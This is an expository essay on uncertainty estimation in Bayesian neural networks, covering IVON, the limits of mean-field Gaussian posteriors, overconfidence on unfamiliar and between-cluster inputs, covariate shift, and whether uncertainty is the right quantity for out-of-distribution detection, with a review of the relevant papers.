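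A simplified linear model in the same paper helps to explain how uncertainty can be low when performance is poor. In this model, a prediction is correct if its error is within a set tolerance, and epistemic uncertainty is calculated from the probability of being correct. The uncertainty peaks when that probability is one half, and is about 0.29 bits whether the model is right 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. During training, a peak followed by a collapse can signal that the model has begun to generalise, but a single low value could mean that the model is usually right or usually wrong.

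Replacing some of the answers in the prompt with random ones raised both the average-entropy term and mutual information, though mutual information rose less with IVON than with Laplace. Qchohi and Rossi interpret this smaller rise as greater robustness to corrupted prompts, but it is a disadvantage for a monitor meant to detect them. The average-entropy term was more dependable in these experiments, rising in proportion to the noise and falling steadily as correct examples accumulated. A monitor for this kind of model should therefore track total entropy or confidence alongside mutual information.

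## Why a Gaussian posterior can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

IVON beat SGD by only a few points at detecting house numbers and flowers as unfamiliar inputs, and in an independent test it won on one pair of datasets out of three. Theorists have proposed several reasons why a Bayesian network might do little better than an ordinary one at this task. The fitted Gaussian may be a poor approximation to the exact posterior. The exact posterior may itself be confident on unfamiliar inputs, because of the prior and the architecture. Or uncertainty about labels may be the wrong quantity for detecting such inputs, even if computed exactly. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a richer approximation won't help if the exact posterior is also overconfident.

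### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network becomes almost certain of its answer as an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, worked out what changes when the weights have a Gaussian distribution. They studied a classifier with two classes, which turns a single score into a probability. Weight noise gives that score a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and a standard approximation to the averaged probability is

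p ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = μ/√(1 + πs²/8)

Far from the data, the network is linear, so multiplying the input by 10 multiplies both μ and s by about 10. Once s is large, the 1 under the square root is negligible, and z approaches about 1.6 times μ/s. The table starts from a mean score of 3.

| Input multiplied by | Confidence without weight noise | With μ/s = 3 | With μ/s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
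| 1 | 0.953 | 0.927 | 0.804 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.992 | 0.831 |

Weight noise therefore stops the confidence from rising to 1, but the confidence can still level off at 0.99. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limit is below 1 even when only the last layer's weights are uncertain. Temperature scaling does not impose such a limit, because a growing score still grows after being divided by a constant.

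A guarantee that confidence stays below 1 can be very weak. The bound for the last layer depends on the length of the mean weight vector divided by the smallest posterior standard deviation. IVON's recommended settings for CIFAR-10 start with a posterior standard deviation σ of about 0.006. If the weight vector has length 1, the bound on z is then about 250, which allows a confidence of practically 1. The true limit may be much lower, especially if noise in earlier layers contributes. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

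Counting the sampled networks' predictions also gives the limit. Far enough away, each sampled ReLU network puts nearly all its probability on one class, so the averaged probability of a class approaches the share of networks that predict it. At a ratio of 3, that share is 99.87 per cent (the formula above is slightly off), and 64 sampled networks would all predict the same class about 92 per cent of the time. This counting method doesn't assume Gaussian weights. Networks sampled from an exact posterior could also predict the same class far from the data, so the Gaussian is not the root of the problem, although a narrow one makes it worse.

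Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the problem to the network's finite number of ReLU units. The mean score grows in proportion to distance and its variance grows as the square of distance, so the ratio μ/s stays constant. They add the effect of infinitely many ReLU units spread across the input space, which makes the variance grow as the cube of distance. The ratio then falls tenfold when the distance grows a hundredfold, and the predicted probabilities approach an even split between the classes. The extra units can be added to a trained network and barely change its predictions near the data.

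A network can have this kind of guarantee without a posterior. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high far from the training data. In a ReLU network, the extra class eventually dominates the original ones as inputs move farther away. These far-away limits, like Hein and colleagues' theorem, do not directly cover real images.

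### Between clusters of training data

Suppose the training inputs for a regression problem form two clusters with a gap between them. Many curves pass through both clusters and diverge in the gap, so uncertainty should rise there. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian sometimes cannot represent this. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Take two inputs p and q on a straight line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point r on the line that is closer to the origin than both of them,

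variance at r ≤ variance at p + variance at q

If the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 in the gap, however wide the gap is. A similar limit applies along lines perpendicular to a plane on which one input coordinate is zero. The limit follows from the independence of the weights, so changing the optimiser, prior or λ cannot remove it.

A network can be certain at the clusters and uncertain between them only if errors from different hidden units cancel at the clusters but not in the gap, which requires correlated weights. With independent output weights and fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is a sum over hidden units of each unit's squared activation times the variance of its output weight, and this sum cannot peak between the clusters. Noise in the first layer complicates the sum but does not remove this limit.

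Foong and colleagues checked whether the exact posterior has the same defect. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a *Gaussian process*, a distribution over functions that matches an infinitely wide Bayesian network and allows exact inference. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters, both methods gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. The mean-field network was as confident there as at the data, so in this case the defect clearly comes from the approximation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a Laplace approximation with a linearised network did far better than mean-field training, and that the usual test splits of standard regression datasets do not test for this failure adequately.

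### Whether depth removes the limit

With two hidden layers, a mean-field network can represent any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function over a bounded region. In Foong and colleagues' construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean at each input, and another computes the desired standard deviation. The output weight on the standard deviation unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so it turns that standard deviation into noise of the right size. All the other weights are nearly fixed.

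Training often fails to find such a solution. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, standard deviations in the gap were often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started training from a posterior that already had suitable uncertainty in the gap, minimising the variational objective removed it. IVON minimises the same kind of objective, and a better optimiser cannot fix a fault in the objective itself.

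The consequences can be serious when uncertainty decides which data to collect. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship propulsion dataset with 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples and then added 50 more, each time picking the one whose prediction was most uncertain. The table gives the test error after all 50 additions. Always predicting the average would score about 1.

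| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, most uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, most uncertain | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Choosing data points by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three or more. For a mean-field network with one hidden layer, it led to about six times the error of random choice because it skipped whole clusters near the centre of the data. Deeper networks avoided most of this added error but showed no clear benefit from choosing by uncertainty.

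Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) are more optimistic in *Liberty or Depth*. They point out that multiplying three weight matrices with independent entries can give a product whose entries are all correlated, so a deep mean-field network can behave like a shallow one with a richer posterior. They also sampled the exact posteriors of small networks with about 1,000 weights. Ignoring correlations distorted the posterior badly in shallow networks, but the distortion fell rapidly with depth.

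Their ImageNet evidence is less reassuring than they suggest. They compared SWAG with and without correlations between weights and described the differences as marginal. On a DenseNet-161, removing the correlations left accuracy unchanged and raised NLL from 0.83 to 0.86. But it also raised ECE from 0.020 to 0.046, and on a ResNet-152 ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.057. It is hard to call a doubled calibration error marginal when the posterior is meant to measure uncertainty.

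The two groups also measured different things. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the shape of the posterior over weights and at benchmark scores, while Foong and colleagues looked at predictions in regions without data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) comes closer to a direct reply by examining uncertainty between clusters of data. A mean-field network with one hidden layer of 100 units showed little extra uncertainty there, while one with three such layers showed a significant amount, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

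Shen and colleagues plot a small example in which IVON's uncertainty rises between clusters, as it should, so mean-field training can succeed on such a problem. But one toy example doesn't show how often it succeeds, and image networks have far more dimensions in which to leave gaps.

### Very wide networks

Mean-field training can also fail by leaving too much uncertainty. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that for regression with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior as the layers get wider. The result applies to fully connected networks of any depth with activations symmetric about zero, such as tanh.

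A Gaussian posterior can stay confident on unfamiliar inputs because of the divergence term in the variational objective. The divergence is zero when the posterior equals the prior, so moving the posterior away from the prior improves the objective only if it lowers the expected loss by more than it raises the divergence. This limits the divergence to an amount that depends on the data but not on the network's width. In a wider network, the same total divergence is spread over more independent weights, and its effect on the network's function shrinks towards zero.

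Coker and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the theorem doesn't extend to ReLU networks, and they say their numerical bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. GPT-2 models trained with IVON did learn from their data. The theorem therefore points to a risk of underfitting but doesn't explain confident mistakes on house numbers. It may help explain why raising λ often improves results, since a larger λ gives the divergence term less weight.

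### One region of good solutions

A Gaussian has a single peak, while the exact posterior of a neural network has many. Variational training minimises the divergence in a direction that favours fitting the Gaussian to one of them. Suppose the exact posterior for a weight has two equal peaks, at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A Gaussian that matches one peak has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. One centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2 covers both peaks but puts most of its mass where the exact posterior has almost none, so its divergence is about 78. Training therefore favours the Gaussian that matches one peak, even though it misses half of the good solutions.

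If the networks at −2 and +2 agree on familiar images but not on a house number, samples from around one peak will never reveal the disagreement. The approximation causes this problem, and the standard remedy is to train several times and combine the results, as five-model IVON and deep ensembles do. Shen and colleagues did not test five-model IVON on house numbers and flowers, so it is still unknown how much the extra peaks would improve detection there.

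### What the prior treats as unfamiliar

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that exact inference would not solve the problem either. They imagine a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data have shown that g is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even at inputs unlike the training data, so the model cannot detect unfamiliar inputs even though its inference is exact.

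Whether disagreement survives away from the data depends on the prior over functions, meaning the range of functions that the architecture and the prior on the weights make plausible before training. Some priors are well suited to detection. A Gaussian process with a *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel treats function values as related only if their inputs are close together. If the prior variance is 1 and the model observes one noise-free value, the variance at distance d is

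1 − exp(−d²/l²)

where l is a length scale that the user chooses. The variance is 0.01 at a tenth of the length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. Uncertainty then works as a measure of distance from the data. Hein and colleagues proved a related result for non-Bayesian networks built from RBF units, whose confidence becomes almost uniform across the classes far from the training data.

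Common neural networks have different priors from the one an RBF kernel gives. D'Angelo and Henning studied infinitely wide networks, for which they could do exact inference, and found that the uncertainty from common architectures did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. Smaller networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly. Changing the activation function can help, since a cosine activation gives a kernel much like the RBF kernel.

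They also expect detecting unfamiliar inputs to conflict with generalisation. For example, a model of electricity demand whose prior includes a daily cycle can learn from a few weeks of data and predict next year with confidence. That confidence is the reason to build in the cycle, but it also means the model will not flag next year as unfamiliar. A prior that makes the model uncertain in every new region would prevent it from extrapolating this way.

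Fixing the prior by adjusting the distribution over individual weights is hard, because nobody knows which weight distribution would make the model unsure about house numbers. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (2018) instead adds noise to training inputs and trains the model to be uncertain about these noisy inputs. Its working hypothesis is that a model trained to be uncertain near the edge of the training data will also be uncertain everywhere beyond it.

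*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) replaces the prior on weights with a Gaussian process prior on functions. During training, the method compares the network with this prior at a chosen set of inputs, called measurement points. On tabular data, its average rank for detecting unfamiliar inputs was 1.5, compared with 2.9 for ordinary mean-field training. On images, it strongly outperformed the other methods when the measurement points came from KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The results depended heavily on the choice of points, so someone still has to decide where the network should be uncertain.

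If exact posteriors can be poor detectors of unfamiliar inputs, a good detection score is weak evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior. D'Angelo and Henning criticise papers on approximate inference for using detection benchmarks in a way that suggests otherwise.

### Averaging under covariate shift

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that doesn't alter how they relate to the correct labels. Dust on a camera lens can cause it. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) examines the risk that posterior averaging makes predictions worse under such a shift. A simple logistic classifier shows how that can happen.

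Suppose 400 pixels around the border are black (value 0) in every training image. The data then provide no information about the weights on these pixels. Weight decay pulls the means of these weights to zero, while their exact posterior keeps the prior's standard deviation, which is 1/√(λδ), or 0.32, with Shen and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10. Now suppose a faulty camera gives every border pixel a value of 0.5.

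The border does not affect the mean network's score, so if the rest of the image gives a score of 2, the network's confidence stays at 0.88. In the sampled networks, the border adds noise to the score with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.316 × √400, or 3.2. Averaged over these networks, the confidence falls to 0.71, and 26 per cent of them predict the other class.

This behaviour is right for a detector, because the image is unlike the training images, but it harms a classifier, because the border has nothing to do with the label. The same posterior variance causes both effects, and a more accurate posterior cannot separate them. A prior under which border pixels are probably irrelevant would protect the classifier but would also stop the detector from flagging the image.

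An actual IVON run would probably produce neither effect. A weight whose input is always zero gets a gradient of zero, so all its curvature samples are zero and h can only decay from h₀ = 0.5. After 200,000 steps with β₂ = 0.99999, h is still 0.068, which gives σ = 0.017 instead of 0.32. The faulty border then adds noise of only 0.17 to the score, and confidence stays at 0.88. Unfinished training can therefore leave the posterior about 18 times too narrow in the weights that should make the network less confident on an unfamiliar input. This problem is separate from the limits of the Gaussian family. A longer run or a smaller h₀ would reduce it, but a smaller h₀ also adds noise at the start of training.

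### Disagreement in large models

Kirsch (2024) found in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that measured epistemic uncertainty can shrink as models grow. The effect is easiest to see when each "model" is itself an ensemble. Suppose half of all trained networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information between single networks is 0.53 bits. If each prediction is instead the average of 16 randomly chosen networks, the averages lie fairly close to 0.5, and the mutual information between them falls to about 0.03 bits. The total entropy is still 1 bit, so disagreement between networks in the same group is now measured as ordinary ambiguity.

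Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over many units whose predictions would differ if we could read them separately. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on MNIST's digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten different sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered nearly as much mutual information as a full ensemble had. This fits the hypothesis, although Kirsch says it doesn't prove that internal averaging causes the decline.

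Lower mutual information does not necessarily mean worse detection. On MNIST, AUROC against Fashion-MNIST rose slightly with width, because the inputs kept their ranking even as all the values shrank. AUROC against house numbers declined slowly when 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were sorted into larger groups. Part of the fall in mutual information in that experiment comes from its design. Larger groups meant fewer groups, down to two, and an estimate from two predictions captures only about half of the full mutual information. The safest conclusion is that a mutual information threshold chosen for a small model cannot be reused for a larger one.

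Kirsch tested ensembles rather than samples from a variational posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues found that averaging IVON's samples helped less as their tabular models grew. This may be a related effect, but they did not measure mutual information on unfamiliar inputs.

A related collapse affects ensembles that share most of their weights. In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) trained 32 output layers on top of one fixed network and compared penalties that make the layers differ in their weights or in their internal activations. The activation penalty raised AUROC for detecting house-number images as unfamiliar from 0.892 to 0.912 on a ResNet-18, and from 0.922 to 0.946 on a larger network. It is therefore worth restoring disagreement in outputs, and differences between weights are a poor substitute. Likewise, weight noise helps detection only to the extent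 that it changes predictions.

### Whether uncertainty is the right detector

Li and colleagues reject using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. They argue that this uncertainty concerns the label, not the source of the input, even for a perfect classifier with unlimited data. They call the resulting detection errors irreducible and argue that the mismatch remains even with larger models, more data, better estimates of epistemic uncertainty, or training on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

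Measured results are compatible with this criticism. IVON's AUROC of 0.892 on house numbers is far better than chance, so its uncertainty does tend to be higher on unfamiliar images. But in about one in nine pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, IVON is more confident on the unfamiliar one. The criticism implies that some of these errors will remain however much the posterior improves, but not how many.

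How much this matters depends on what the detector is for, and D'Angelo and Henning note that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input. A classifier of cats and dogs that only needs to avoid wrong answers can accept a strange photograph of a cat if it labels the cat correctly. The danger is that it confidently labels an aeroplane "dog", so the relevant quantity is its uncertainty about the label. A system that must report every input from a new source needs a measure of where inputs come from, and uncertainty about labels can only be a rough proxy for that.

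The obvious alternatives can also fail. Li and colleagues also criticize detectors that measure distance in a network's internal features, because a large distance need not mean that an input is out of distribution. They find fundamental limitations in models that estimate how probable each input is, too. Gillis and colleagues test a detector that learns projections of the features that are close to zero on familiar images and flags any image with large values. On a small network trained on five of CIFAR-10's classes, its AUROC against house numbers was 0.223, much worse than guessing, because it rated the house numbers as more familiar than the training classes. With a stronger network, the same method reached 0.792.
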